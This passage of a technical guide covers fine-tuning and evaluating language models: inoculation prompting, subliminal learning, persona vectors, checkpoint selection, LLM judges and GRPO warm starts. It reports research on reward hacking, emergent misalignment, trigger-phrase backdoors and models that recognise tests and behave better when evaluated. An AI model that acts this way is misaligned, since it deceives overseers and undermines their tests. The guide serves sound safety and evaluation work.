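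The gradient helps explain why this can work. If a token that expresses the trait has a probability of 0.1 under the ordinary prompt, training pushes it up with a strength of 0.9. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.8, the strength falls to 0.2. What the model still learns about the trait is also tied to a prompt that contains the instruction.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on responses that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once they removed the instruction. The method also reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code. Wichers and colleagues (2025) independently used it on code that cheats by working only on the supplied test. When they requested such code in the training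 prompts, the model learned less of the cheating and still improved at programming.

Both groups found that an instruction works better if it brings out the trait before training. The developer therefore has to know what the trait is and find a prompt that produces it. The trait may also return if a later prompt resembles the training instruction, so the developer should test the model with system prompts that customers might write. The café owner who asks for a more positive answer could easily trigger flattery, even though the developer had inoculated the model against it with "always agree with the user".

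The approach can also help in RL. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic told a model during training that exploiting faulty tests was acceptable. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but its misalignment in other situations fell by 75% to 90%.

### Subliminal learning

A dataset can also pass on a trait without any example that expresses it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Models fine-tuned on number lists from a misaligned model also became misaligned, even after the team removed numbers with sinister associations.

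The main condition is that teacher and student start from the same weights, or very similar ones. A simplified version of the team's proof shows why. Suppose both start at $\theta_0$, and the teacher has moved a small distance $\Delta$ from there. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One step of training the student to match them, with a squared-error loss and learning rate $\eta$, moves its weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

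$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

To a first approximation, the student can't move away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. With different starting weights, training on the same outputs no longer moves the student towards the teacher's change, and transfer between unrelated models mostly failed. Putting the number lists in a model's prompt didn't pass on the trait either. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) found that the effect is fragile and that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

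This complicates the advice to use on-policy data. A developer who generates demonstrations with an earlier fine-tuned copy of the same model gets responses close to the student's own, which may reduce forgetting. But if that copy has a hidden fault, the student is prone to inherit it, and reading or filtering the responses may not reveal the fault. It is safer to generate data from a checkpoint that has passed its own behavioural tests.

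### Persona vectors

Calculating a persona vector, a trait's direction in the activations, works much as it does for the Assistant Axis. The developer first prompts the model to answer questions while showing the trait, then prompts it to answer them while avoiding the trait. At a chosen layer, the vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+}h(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-}h(x),$$

where $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the two sets of responses and $h(x)$ is the average activation over a response's tokens. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Persona Vectors*, mainly with vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

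They found that fine-tuning shifts a model's activations along these vectors. The size of the shift had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the fine-tuned model showed the trait. The developer can also make a prediction before training by comparing each demonstration $y$ with the model's own response $y'$ to the same prompt:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\langle h(x_i,y_i),\hat v\rangle - \langle h(x_i,y'_i),\hat v\rangle\big],$$

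where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. Suppose the café demonstrations have an average projection of 4 on the sycophancy vector, and the model's own responses have an average of 1. The difference of 3 suggests that training will make the model more sycophantic. The same calculation for a single example can flag it for review, and in real chat data this found problematic examples that an LLM judge had missed.

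The vector can also prevent a shift. During training, the developer adds $\alpha v$ to the activations $h$, where $v$ points towards the unwanted trait and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Because the added vector already supplies the trait, fitting the data requires less change to the weights in that direction. The developer stops adding the vector when training ends. In the original experiments, this limited the shift and preserved general knowledge better than training normally and then steering the finished model away from the trait.

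#### Where extraction fails

All these uses depend on a good vector. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (July 2026), Zeng, Emami and Choi audited 53 traits in two open models. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model already scored at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering added little. A trait was steerable if its score started lower and steering raised it by at least 10 points, and intractable if steering had little effect or they couldn't extract a usable vector.

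| Model | Steerable | Natural | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 24 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 29 | 5, plus "evil" |

The researchers could not extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples, which left $D^+$ empty. A developer may thus be unable to monitor a well-protected model for the trait that matters most. The researchers instead extracted the vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral. Adding it to the original model gave an average evil score of 61.6 at the best setting, although scores varied widely between responses. In some responses, the model flagged the harmful direction in its written reasoning and refused.

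Vectors can also interfere with each other. When Zeng and colleagues added two at once to Qwen3-8B, both traits became much weaker in 40 of 171 pairs, and in all 40 both traits were steerable. Someone who wants to prevent several shifts in one training run should first check that the vectors don't interfere.

The audit has its own weaknesses. gpt-oss-20b judged the responses, including its own, and the team didn't compare the vectors with random vectors of the same length. They also didn't test whether the vectors could be used to predict or prevent changes during training, so the evidence for those uses still comes mainly from tests on smaller models and fewer traits.

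### Remedies in order of cost

The easiest remedy is to change the data or their framing. The developer can remove examples that a persona vector or risk score flags, or rewrite the prompts to give an innocent reason for an odd response. If the model is losing abilities, the developer can sample new responses at each epoch, which takes more compute but keeps the data close to what the current model would write.

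The next step is to mix in other data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, still above the original 5.5%. Using 1,000 examples didn't lower it further (22.1%). In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), the trained models wrote new responses to 5% of their earlier safety prompts. Adding these to maths data reduced the loss of safety. Mixed-in safety data can also make a fault harder to find. In an attack by Qi and colleagues, a model was trained on refusals and on harmful answers to requests containing a trigger phrase. Its harmful rate was 4.2% on plain requests and 63.3% with the trigger.

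Lowering the learning rate requires at least one more training run. Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting in SFT, but the model then scored lower on the new task, even with more epochs. In *Robust Policy Optimization*, a higher rate gave slightly lower safety and a higher KL divergence, though the lower rate would reach the same divergence with more steps. A developer who lowers the rate should therefore compare checkpoints with equal scores on the new task.

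A KL penalty costs more because the software must also run a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss becomes

$$L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x))\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the experiments by Diao and colleagues, a KL penalty helped Qwen3-4B but not the two larger models, and it reduced the 32-billion-parameter model's maths score from 66.5 to 53.6. The choice of prompts $x$ also matters. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a penalty on new-task prompts protects old abilities only when the new data are close enough to the old. For the order extractor, the penalty should therefore cover ordinary questions and dangerous requests as well as emails. There are also methods that restrict the weights directly. SafeLoRA, as *Safety Measurements for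 Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes it, takes the difference between an aligned model and its unaligned version, and projects LoRA updates onto it when they point too far away.

The most expensive remedy is to go back to the checkpoint from before SFT and retrain on corrected data. OpenAI restored good behaviour to its insecure-code model with only about 120 examples of secure code, but the earlier results on triggers show that a model can pass ordinary tests and still be faulty. If the cause was a faulty teacher or a large share of bad demonstrations, retraining is safer than adding another round of SFT. A developer who used LoRA can discard the adapter and keep the original weights.

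## Evaluating the model during the run

A training run usually saves a checkpoint every few hundred updates, and the developer has to decide which one to keep. The software reports the loss throughout the run with almost no extra computation. But the loss measures how well the model predicts the demonstrations, so the developer also needs to test the model's own outputs.

### What the two losses measure

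Training loss is the average loss on the examples the model is learning from. If it doesn't fall, there is probably a problem with the code or the learning rate. If it gets close to zero, the model has memorised the demonstrations. Validation loss is the same measure on demonstrations kept out of training. If it falls too, the model is learning something that carries over to new examples, but a rise is harder to interpret.

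The experiments on repeated examples by Kopiczko and colleagues used SFT alone, with no RL afterwards. As the number of epochs rose, the Olmo model's training loss approached zero and its validation loss rose substantially, which normally indicates overfitting. But accuracy on maths and science problems improved and then levelled off:

| Epochs | Training tokens predicted correctly | Average accuracy |
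|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 17.2% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 27.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 36.5% |
| 16 | 98.0% | 38.5% |
| 32 | 100% | 38.8% |
| 128 | 100% | 38.4% |

Each row is a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule, so the table doesn't follow one model through training. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model peaked at 8 epochs, when it predicted 96.1% of the training tokens correctly, so waiting for nearly 100% would have meant training past the peak.

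Validation loss can rise while behaviour improves. Suppose a held-out café demonstration has two important tokens. The first determines whether the assistant keeps its objection, and training raises its probability from 0.6 to 0.99. The second is the word "takings", where "revenue" would do just as well. Training shifts probability to "revenue", so that of "takings" falls from 0.3 to 0.01. The mean loss on the two tokens rises from 0.86 to 2.31, although the model now keeps its objection more reliably.

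*TMS* (2026) describes this penalty on correct answers that differ from the single reference. A small Qwen model's validation loss on maths problems reached its lowest point after 1,000 updates and then rose. However, the paper links the rise to the loss of earlier abilities as well, so the developer shouldn't ignore a rising loss. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) gives a related explanation from pretraining. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends on whether the model gives the right option a higher probability than the others, and the gap between them can widen even as the loss on the right option rises.

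Sometimes a rising validation loss does mean the model is memorising. *Vectorizing Classical Tamil* (2026) trained a small model to write commentaries on Tamil verse. Its validation loss was lowest after 4 of 20 epochs, so the researchers went back to that checkpoint. They inspected five commentaries on held-out verses; four began with the same phrase, and they found long passages copied from the training set. The loss curve had the same shape as in the Olmo experiments, but reading a few samples showed that this model was memorising.

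### A test plan for each checkpoint

For the café assistant, the plan could look like this:

| Test | Example | When to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour on held-out prompts | The owner of a bakery asks for a more positive view of a bad plan | Every checkpoint |
| Same behaviour on a different kind of prompt | A student wants praise for a weak essay | Every checkpoint |
| Cases where the behaviour should not appear | The owner shows that the rent figure was wrong | Every checkpoint |
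| General abilities | Maths, code and checkable instructions | A short version at every checkpoint, the full tests at the end |
| Refusals | Dangerous requests, and harmless ones that sound dangerous | A short version at every checkpoint, the full set at the end |
| Persona | Ten-turn conversations, including attempts to make the model drop its character | Every few checkpoints, with human readers at the end |

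When the trained behaviour is a format, a program can score the first three tests, so they take little effort to run. The student's essay matters because training on data that resemble a test can hide a fault that remains elsewhere. Every test should also be run on the untrained model, with the same prompts and sampling settings, so that the scores can be compared.

A drop in scores at one checkpoint isn't always a reason to stop training. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained base models on 20,480 maths examples with long written-out reasoning and tested them throughout eight epochs. Scores on code, science and instruction following often fell at first, then recovered and passed their starting level. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model finished at 55.1% on a code test, up from 37.5%. A developer who looked only at an early checkpoint would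 have concluded that maths training harms other abilities.

Response length helped show what stage a model had reached. Responses became much longer early on, when scores were often at their lowest, and shortened as scores recovered. Under the most aggressive schedule, with a high constant learning rate for 16 epochs, scores later fell broadly, even in maths, and responses grew longer again. Developers can record length at every checkpoint with no extra work.

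These results apply to long reasoning on base models, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse even at late checkpoints. Yu and colleagues cite Jin and colleagues (2025), who found that scores outside the training domain instead rose and then fell. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that such scores fluctuated a lot during ordinary SFT. It is therefore worth looking at the next checkpoint before acting on a drop.

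Refusals need their own test because they can get worse while everything else improves. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues, attacks with harmful requests succeeded much more often after training on long reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter model often began with a warning and then generated a justification for answering, for example that the request was "for educational purposes". An automatic check found such reasoning in 67.3% of its responses to harmful requests, up from 6.3% before training. Training on the same maths solutions without the long reasoning raised the figure less, to 31.0%.

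### Sampling error

If a checkpoint succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ independent prompts, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 97% success on 300 prompts, the margin of error is 1.9 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 95% to 99%. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts. Sampling three responses to each of 100 prompts doesn't count as 300 prompts, because responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

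The formula breaks down when there are no failures, because it gives a margin of zero. Instead, the developer can ask how high the true failure rate $q$ could be while still leaving a 5% chance of a clean result:

$$(1-q)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad q \approx 0.01.$$

A model that produces no failures in 300 prompts could still have a failure rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% at the same confidence takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

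When two checkpoints answer the same prompts, the most informative prompts are the ones where their results differ. Suppose one checkpoint fails on 9 of 300 prompts and the other on 15. If the 15 include all 9, the second checkpoint is worse on six prompts and better on none. Two equally good checkpoints would produce a split at least this uneven only about 3% of the time. If the failures don't overlap at all, the split is 15 to 9, and equally good checkpoints would produce one at least that uneven about 31% of the time.

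### Why the best score is too high

Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint also selects for luck, so the winning score tends to be too high. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints on 300 prompts, and every checkpoint has a true success rate of 90%. Each score has a standard error of 1.7 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, or about 93.2%. On new prompts, the chosen checkpoint would score about 90%.

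Checkpoints from the same run share many of their errors, so the inflation is usually smaller than this. It can also grow, because developers often use the same test set to choose the learning rate, the data mixture and the number of epochs.

The remedy is a final test set that nobody uses until the developer has made all these choices. The developer picks a checkpoint using the development set, runs it once on the final set and reports that score. If a disappointing score leads the developer to try another checkpoint, the final set has influenced the selection, and an unbiased estimate requires new prompts.

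### How far to trust an LLM judge

Personas and open-ended answers usually need an LLM judge, whose own errors add to the sampling error. The usual check is to compare its verdicts with human labels, but raw agreement can mislead. Suppose people say that 95% of replies are in character. A judge that approves every reply agrees with them 95% of the time and detects no failures. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

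$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the judge and the people actually agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by luck alone. Here both are 0.95, so kappa is zero.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models with about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where people choose between two chat answers, the judges agreed with people 85% of the time, but kappa was only about 0.48. The paper attributes this gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it, because 85% agreement on three equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.78. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called ties. If the kappa includes them, much of the gap may come from judges choosing a winner where people called a tie.

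A judge that does well on one task may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but came second to last on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. The developer should therefore test the judge on a few hundred labelled responses of the kind it will grade.

The direction of a judge's errors matters as well as their number. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers to legal questions. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of the answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, so it put the model's accuracy at 62.1% when people put it at 72.0%. If this error is constant, it won't change which checkpoint ranks first, but it could make a model that meets a 70% threshold appear to fail it. Other judges err towards leniency. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) traced most of its judge's disagreements with people to superficial keyword matching or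 too much leniency.

#### Biases and repeated grading

Judges can favour a response because of its position. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts when a test was repeated (reliability 0.992), but its choices between two responses split about 69 to 31 by position. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no such bias. When comparing two checkpoints, the developer should show each pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdict is the same both times. All 21 judges showed very little preference for longer answers, though the test used only one comparison prompt.

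Some judges also change their verdicts from run to run. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority. A majority vote took 11 repeats to match the 50-run result 95% of the time. Three repeats would have been enough if the errors had been spread evenly, but many questions had stable verdicts while a few were split almost 50/50. It therefore makes sense to grade everything three times and add repeats only where the verdicts disagree.

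The study used only 29 tasks and deliberately chose pairs of responses that were similar in quality. The order of the responses also varied at random, so position bias may explain some of the changes. Rewording the judge's prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested.

The judge's instructions, model version and settings should therefore stay fixed for the whole run. If any of these changes, the judge has to grade the earlier checkpoints again. A rubric of specific questions leaves less to interpretation than a score out of ten. For the café assistant, the questions could be whether the reply says that the rent exceeds the takings, whether it acknowledges the lease, and whether it withdraws the objection without the assistant being given new facts.

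Repeating the judge's scoring removes only random errors, so it doesn't help with a consistent bias. A second judge may not help much either, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Human readers should check a sample from each stage of the run, since later checkpoints may have learned phrases that happen to raise the judge's scores.

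### Models that recognise a test

Test results can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is roughly the chance that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one. The newest model from each of three commercial developers scored highest in its family.

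This measures whether a model can recognise testing when asked. It doesn't show that the model thinks about testing unprompted or acts on the thought. The scores also depend on the transcripts used. For real conversations, 11% of the variation in scores depended on which model had written the replies.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two studies. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, while Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being tested. Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities. Still, one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the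 model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

A model may also become more or less likely to recognise tests during training, which complicates comparisons between checkpoints. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. If a later checkpoint refuses more dangerous requests, part of the improvement may come from recognising the test more often.

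Developers can make tests harder to recognise by using real messages, with permission, and leaving in the typing errors and irrelevant details. They can also ask a model to sort the test prompts from real ones, then rewrite those it identifies easily. Another check is to run an obviously artificial version and a realistic version of the same case. If the model behaves better in the artificial one, the test scores are probably too high, but equal scores don't prove that it recognised neither version as a test.

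A developer with access to the weights can also examine the model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use these to separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. Hua and colleagues adjusted their model's activations during a test, which made it behave as it did with real users.

### Choosing between four checkpoints

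Suppose the office-supplies firm fine-tunes one assistant to extract orders and to answer customers in a friendly, frank manner. These results are invented. The tests use 300 emails, 1,000 general questions and 200 conversations:

| Checkpoint | Validation loss | Valid records | General ability | In character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.92 | 82.0% | 71.0% | 92.0% |
| A, 200 updates | 0.31 | 94.0% | 70.8% | 92.0% |
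| B, 400 updates | 0.33 | 97.0% | 70.1% | 91.0% |
| C, 600 updates | 0.38 | 98.3% | 67.9% | 86.5% |
| D, 800 updates | 0.46 | 99.0% | 64.2% | 78.0% |

Before the run, the firm decided that at least 95% of records must be valid, and that general ability and persona may each fall by at most 3 points. B is the only checkpoint that meets all three requirements. Validation loss alone would have led the firm to choose A, which has too many invalid records, and the share of valid records alone would have led it to D, which has lost much of its persona.

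C beats B by four emails out of 300, which is well within sampling error. C's persona score is 4.5 points lower than B's, which could also be chance if the firm ignores the pairing of prompts, but C has no clear benefit to justify the possible harm. D's persona score is 13 points below B's, too large a difference to attribute to chance. Constrained decoding could also fix most of B's remaining format errors, whereas restoring D's lost character would take more training.

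The firm would then run B once on the final test set. If the firm planned to continue with RL, it might choose a different checkpoint, since the one that works best alone isn't always the best start for RL. In *SignalReasoner* (2026), for example, the last SFT checkpoint gave worse results after RL than an earlier one.

### Stopping rules fixed in advance

Developers who decide when to stop while watching the scores can easily find a reason to continue until a lucky result appears. It is better to write the rules down before the run:

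1. Set a maximum number of updates and the points at which to test.
2. Pause at once if the model stops ending its responses or starts answering plainly dangerous requests that it used to refuse.
3. If any other score falls below its limit, repeat that test with new prompts. Stop if the next checkpoint is also below the limit.
4. Stop if the target behaviour hasn't improved by more than the sampling margin over three checkpoints.
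5. Among the checkpoints that meet every limit, keep the earliest whose target score is within the margin of the best.
6. Use the final test set once, and decide beforehand what a failure will lead to.

The third rule needs an exception when a base model is being trained on long reasoning, because its scores may fall before they recover. The developer can set a period at the start during which a fall in general ability doesn't end the run, but the refusal limit should apply throughout.

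If an early checkpoint performs best, a new run planned to end at that point may do even better. The learning rate is usually still high in the middle of a run, but a shorter run would lower it before ending.

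## Why reinforcement learning is often started from a fine-tuned model

Developers can run RL directly on a base model, but they usually fine-tune it first so that some of its responses earn a reward. Whether a model needs this depends on what it can already do.

### How GRPO learns from a group of responses

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common RL method for language models. For each prompt, it works in four steps:

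1. Sample a group of $G$ responses from the current policy.
2. Give each response $i$ a reward $r_i$.
3. Calculate each response's advantage, which compares its reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

4. Update the weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

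Suppose a travel agent model attempts a booking eight times and succeeds once, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the successful response has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has one of −0.38. If four attempts had succeeded, the advantages would be 1 and −1, so a success is reinforced more strongly when it is rare.

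The update maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the response's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Clipping limits how far one group can move the policy. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, for example, there is no further gain from raising a good response's probability once it is 1.2 times the original. The last term is the usual KL penalty.

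An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, point out that this prediction is difficult when the reasoning is long, because the model writing the response may later revise it. GRPO doesn't need the second model because it compares each response's reward with the group's average.

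If all eight responses have the same reward, every advantage is zero. Only the KL penalty can then change the weights, and it contains no information about how to do the task.

### The arithmetic of rare successes

If each response succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is

$$1-(1-p)^8-p^8.$$

| Success rate | Groups with mixed results | Responses needed per mixed group, on average |
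|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1,003 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 103 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 99% | 7.7% | 103 |

At a success rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of the groups are wasted. If a round of SFT raises the rate to 10%, the same number of responses produces about 70 times as many useful groups. This is the main argument for a warm start. The last row shows that the model also learns little from RL on tasks it almost always completes.

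Larger groups don't solve the problem. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 16 is about twice as likely to have mixed results as a group of eight, but it also takes twice as much compute to generate.

An average success rate can also be misleading. If a model always completes one of ten tasks and never completes the other nine, its average is 10%, but it produces no mixed groups. Jiang and colleagues describe methods that select tasks of intermediate difficulty to avoid this waste. They can help only if the model sometimes succeeds on some of the tasks.

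Partial credit is another option, because it makes ties less common. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it can magnify trivial differences. In a group of four with rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the last response has an advantage of 1.73, the same as if the rewards were 0, 0, 0 and 1. When all the responses are about equally bad, the update may strengthen whatever accidental feature produced the extra 0.01.

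### DeepSeek-R1 and its cold start

The term "cold start" became common through DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The team first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base using reinforcement learning alone, because they suspected that human-written reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

The model received a short prompt template with instructions to give its reasoning and then an answer, each inside its own tags. The reward combined scores for a correct answer and for using the tags. During 10,400 updates, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches.

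RL could begin without SFT here because the base model already solved some problems. Guo and colleagues sampled answers in groups of 16, and a success rate of 15.6% on every question would give both right and wrong answers in 93% of groups. They also say that the pretraining data contained a lot of maths and code, and that some web pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models. RL might not have worked as well from a base model with less exposure to reasoning.

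R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. Its training had also covered only reasoning tasks, so it was weaker at writing and general questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the team therefore built a set of several thousand demonstrations:

1. They sampled several solutions to each problem from R1-Zero.
2. They kept solutions with a correct answer and a readable format, filtering out repetition and mixed languages.
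3. People rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model followed those examples to rewrite more.
4. People checked the rewritten versions.

The team fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on this set before starting RL. They say they did this mainly to give users a better experience, so the original cold start wasn't a remedy for sparse rewards. The rewritten reasoning often used "I", and the team warns that this could make people trust the model more than they should.

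The table shows scores from several stages of training. The final model had gone through another round of SFT, on reasoning and general data, and another round of RL.

| Model | Checkable instructions (IFEval) | Open-ended chat (ArenaHard) | Maths (AIME 2024) | Code (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, RL only | 46.6 | 53.6 | 77.9 | 50.0 |
| R1 after the cold start | 71.7 | 77.0 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
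| R1 after the first RL stage | 72.0 | 73.2 | 74.0 | 63.5 |
| Final R1 | 83.3 | 92.3 | 79.8 | 65.9 |

The model in the second row follows instructions much better than R1-Zero but is worse at maths, which the team attributes to the small size of the cold-start set. It had not been through RL, so the fairer comparison is with the base model. Fine-tuning on a few thousand demonstrations raised the AIME score from about 15.6% to 59.0%. The computation needed to find the solutions had already gone into training R1-Zero.

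SFT didn't fully solve the language problem. During the next RL stage, the team added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

More recently, developers have moved part of the warm start to an earlier stage. For the largest K2-Horizon model, RL began straight after midtraining, but the midtraining data included records of agents carrying out tasks. The model had so seen many relevant demonstrations before RL, although the developers didn't call that training SFT.

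### Tests with tools and structured output

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to avoid using powerful tools unnecessarily. Each task offered three tools with limited permissions and three with broader ones, such as an administrator's override. All six could complete the task, but the limited tools returned a temporary error on the first call and worked on the second.

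The RL reward was 1 for completing the task with limited tools and −1 for using a powerful tool before trying all the limited ones. Most other failures earned 0.1, and small adjustments for length and efficiency applied throughout. When the team ran GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 without SFT, the model's reward quickly fell to near zero and stayed there. When they ran it after SFT on 1,994 demonstrations, the reward rose steadily to near the maximum. The team also trained two other Qwen models with SFT and RL, but they report results without SFT only for this one.

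The researchers suggest that the model without SFT rarely wrote valid tool calls or found a successful sequence of actions. The model may instead have avoided the −1 penalty by doing very little, which would also earn a reward close to zero. Before any training, it used powerful tools unnecessarily in more than 18.9% of the benchmark tasks, so it could write some valid calls. The published reward curve is consistent with both explanations.

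In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) tested two models on a different structured task. The models read a description of a business process and wrote a JSON record that software converts into a flow chart. Each valid chart received three scores from 0 to 1. The syntactic score measures whether the chart follows the notation's rules, the pragmatic score measures how easy it is to understand, and the semantic score measures how closely it matches a reference chart.

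The team ran RL with a close relative of GRPO, using groups of four. The reward was the average of the three scores, or −1 for an invalid chart. Some runs began with SFT on 1,552 examples, while others started directly from the instruction-tuned models:

| Model | SFT before RL | Syntactic | Pragmatic | Semantic | Valid charts out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
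| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 0.664 | 0.885 | 0.546 | 88 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Yes | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | No | 0.875 | 0.920 | 0.601 | 94 |

On descriptions where both versions produced a valid chart, SFT raised Llama's syntactic score by 0.262, its pragmatic score by 0.049 and its semantic score by 0.036. Qwen's gains of 0.017 in syntactic score and 0.003 in pragmatic score could be due to chance, but its semantic score fell by a statistically significant 0.032.

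Rombach and colleagues conclude that SFT was indispensable for Llama in their set-up. They think Llama's responses without it were all so poor that comparing them mostly produced noise. But their other runs make both the conclusion and the explanation less certain. When they repeated the comparison with separately written code for the same reward, the average syntactic scores with and without SFT differed by only 0.03. SFT still made a large difference to validity, with 101 valid charts compared with 39.

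When the reward gave most weight to the semantic score, Llama did better without SFT. It produced 93 valid charts, against 38 with SFT, and had higher average scores on all three measures. Its initial responses must therefore have contained enough useful differences for RL to work at least once. Each configuration was trained only once, so 0.262 is a poor guide to the benefit another developer should expect.

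### What the demonstrations supply

The simplest thing SFT contributes is valid syntax. The model doesn't have to produce it reliably before RL starts, only often enough for RL to reinforce it. After SFT alone, Llama produced 36 valid charts out of 105, and RL from that checkpoint raised the number to 102 in the main run. If every prompt had the SFT checkpoint's success rate, about 80% of groups of four outputs would contain both valid and invalid charts.

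Demonstrations can also supply a strategy for the task. In the tool experiment, an agent could earn the full reward only by calling a limited tool again after an error. Suppose an agent writes valid calls 90% of the time but retries after only 1% of errors. Its chance of success is

$$0.9\times 0.01\times 0.9 \approx 0.8\%,$$

so only about 6% of groups of eight have mixed results. If demonstrations raise the retry rate to 50%, the success rate becomes about 41% and 98% of the groups have mixed results. Training only on the syntax of single calls would have missed the main problem. Yang and colleagues used demonstrations that compared the tools' permissions and showed how to respond to temporary errors.

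Checking and backtracking can help on many tasks, because a model that sometimes goes back and corrects a mistake can still reach the right answer. For this reason, the DeepSeek cold-start set favoured reasoning that included reflection and verification. Those demonstrations improved maths scores a lot, but they also taught solution methods and longer responses, so the gain can't be credited to checking and backtracking alone.

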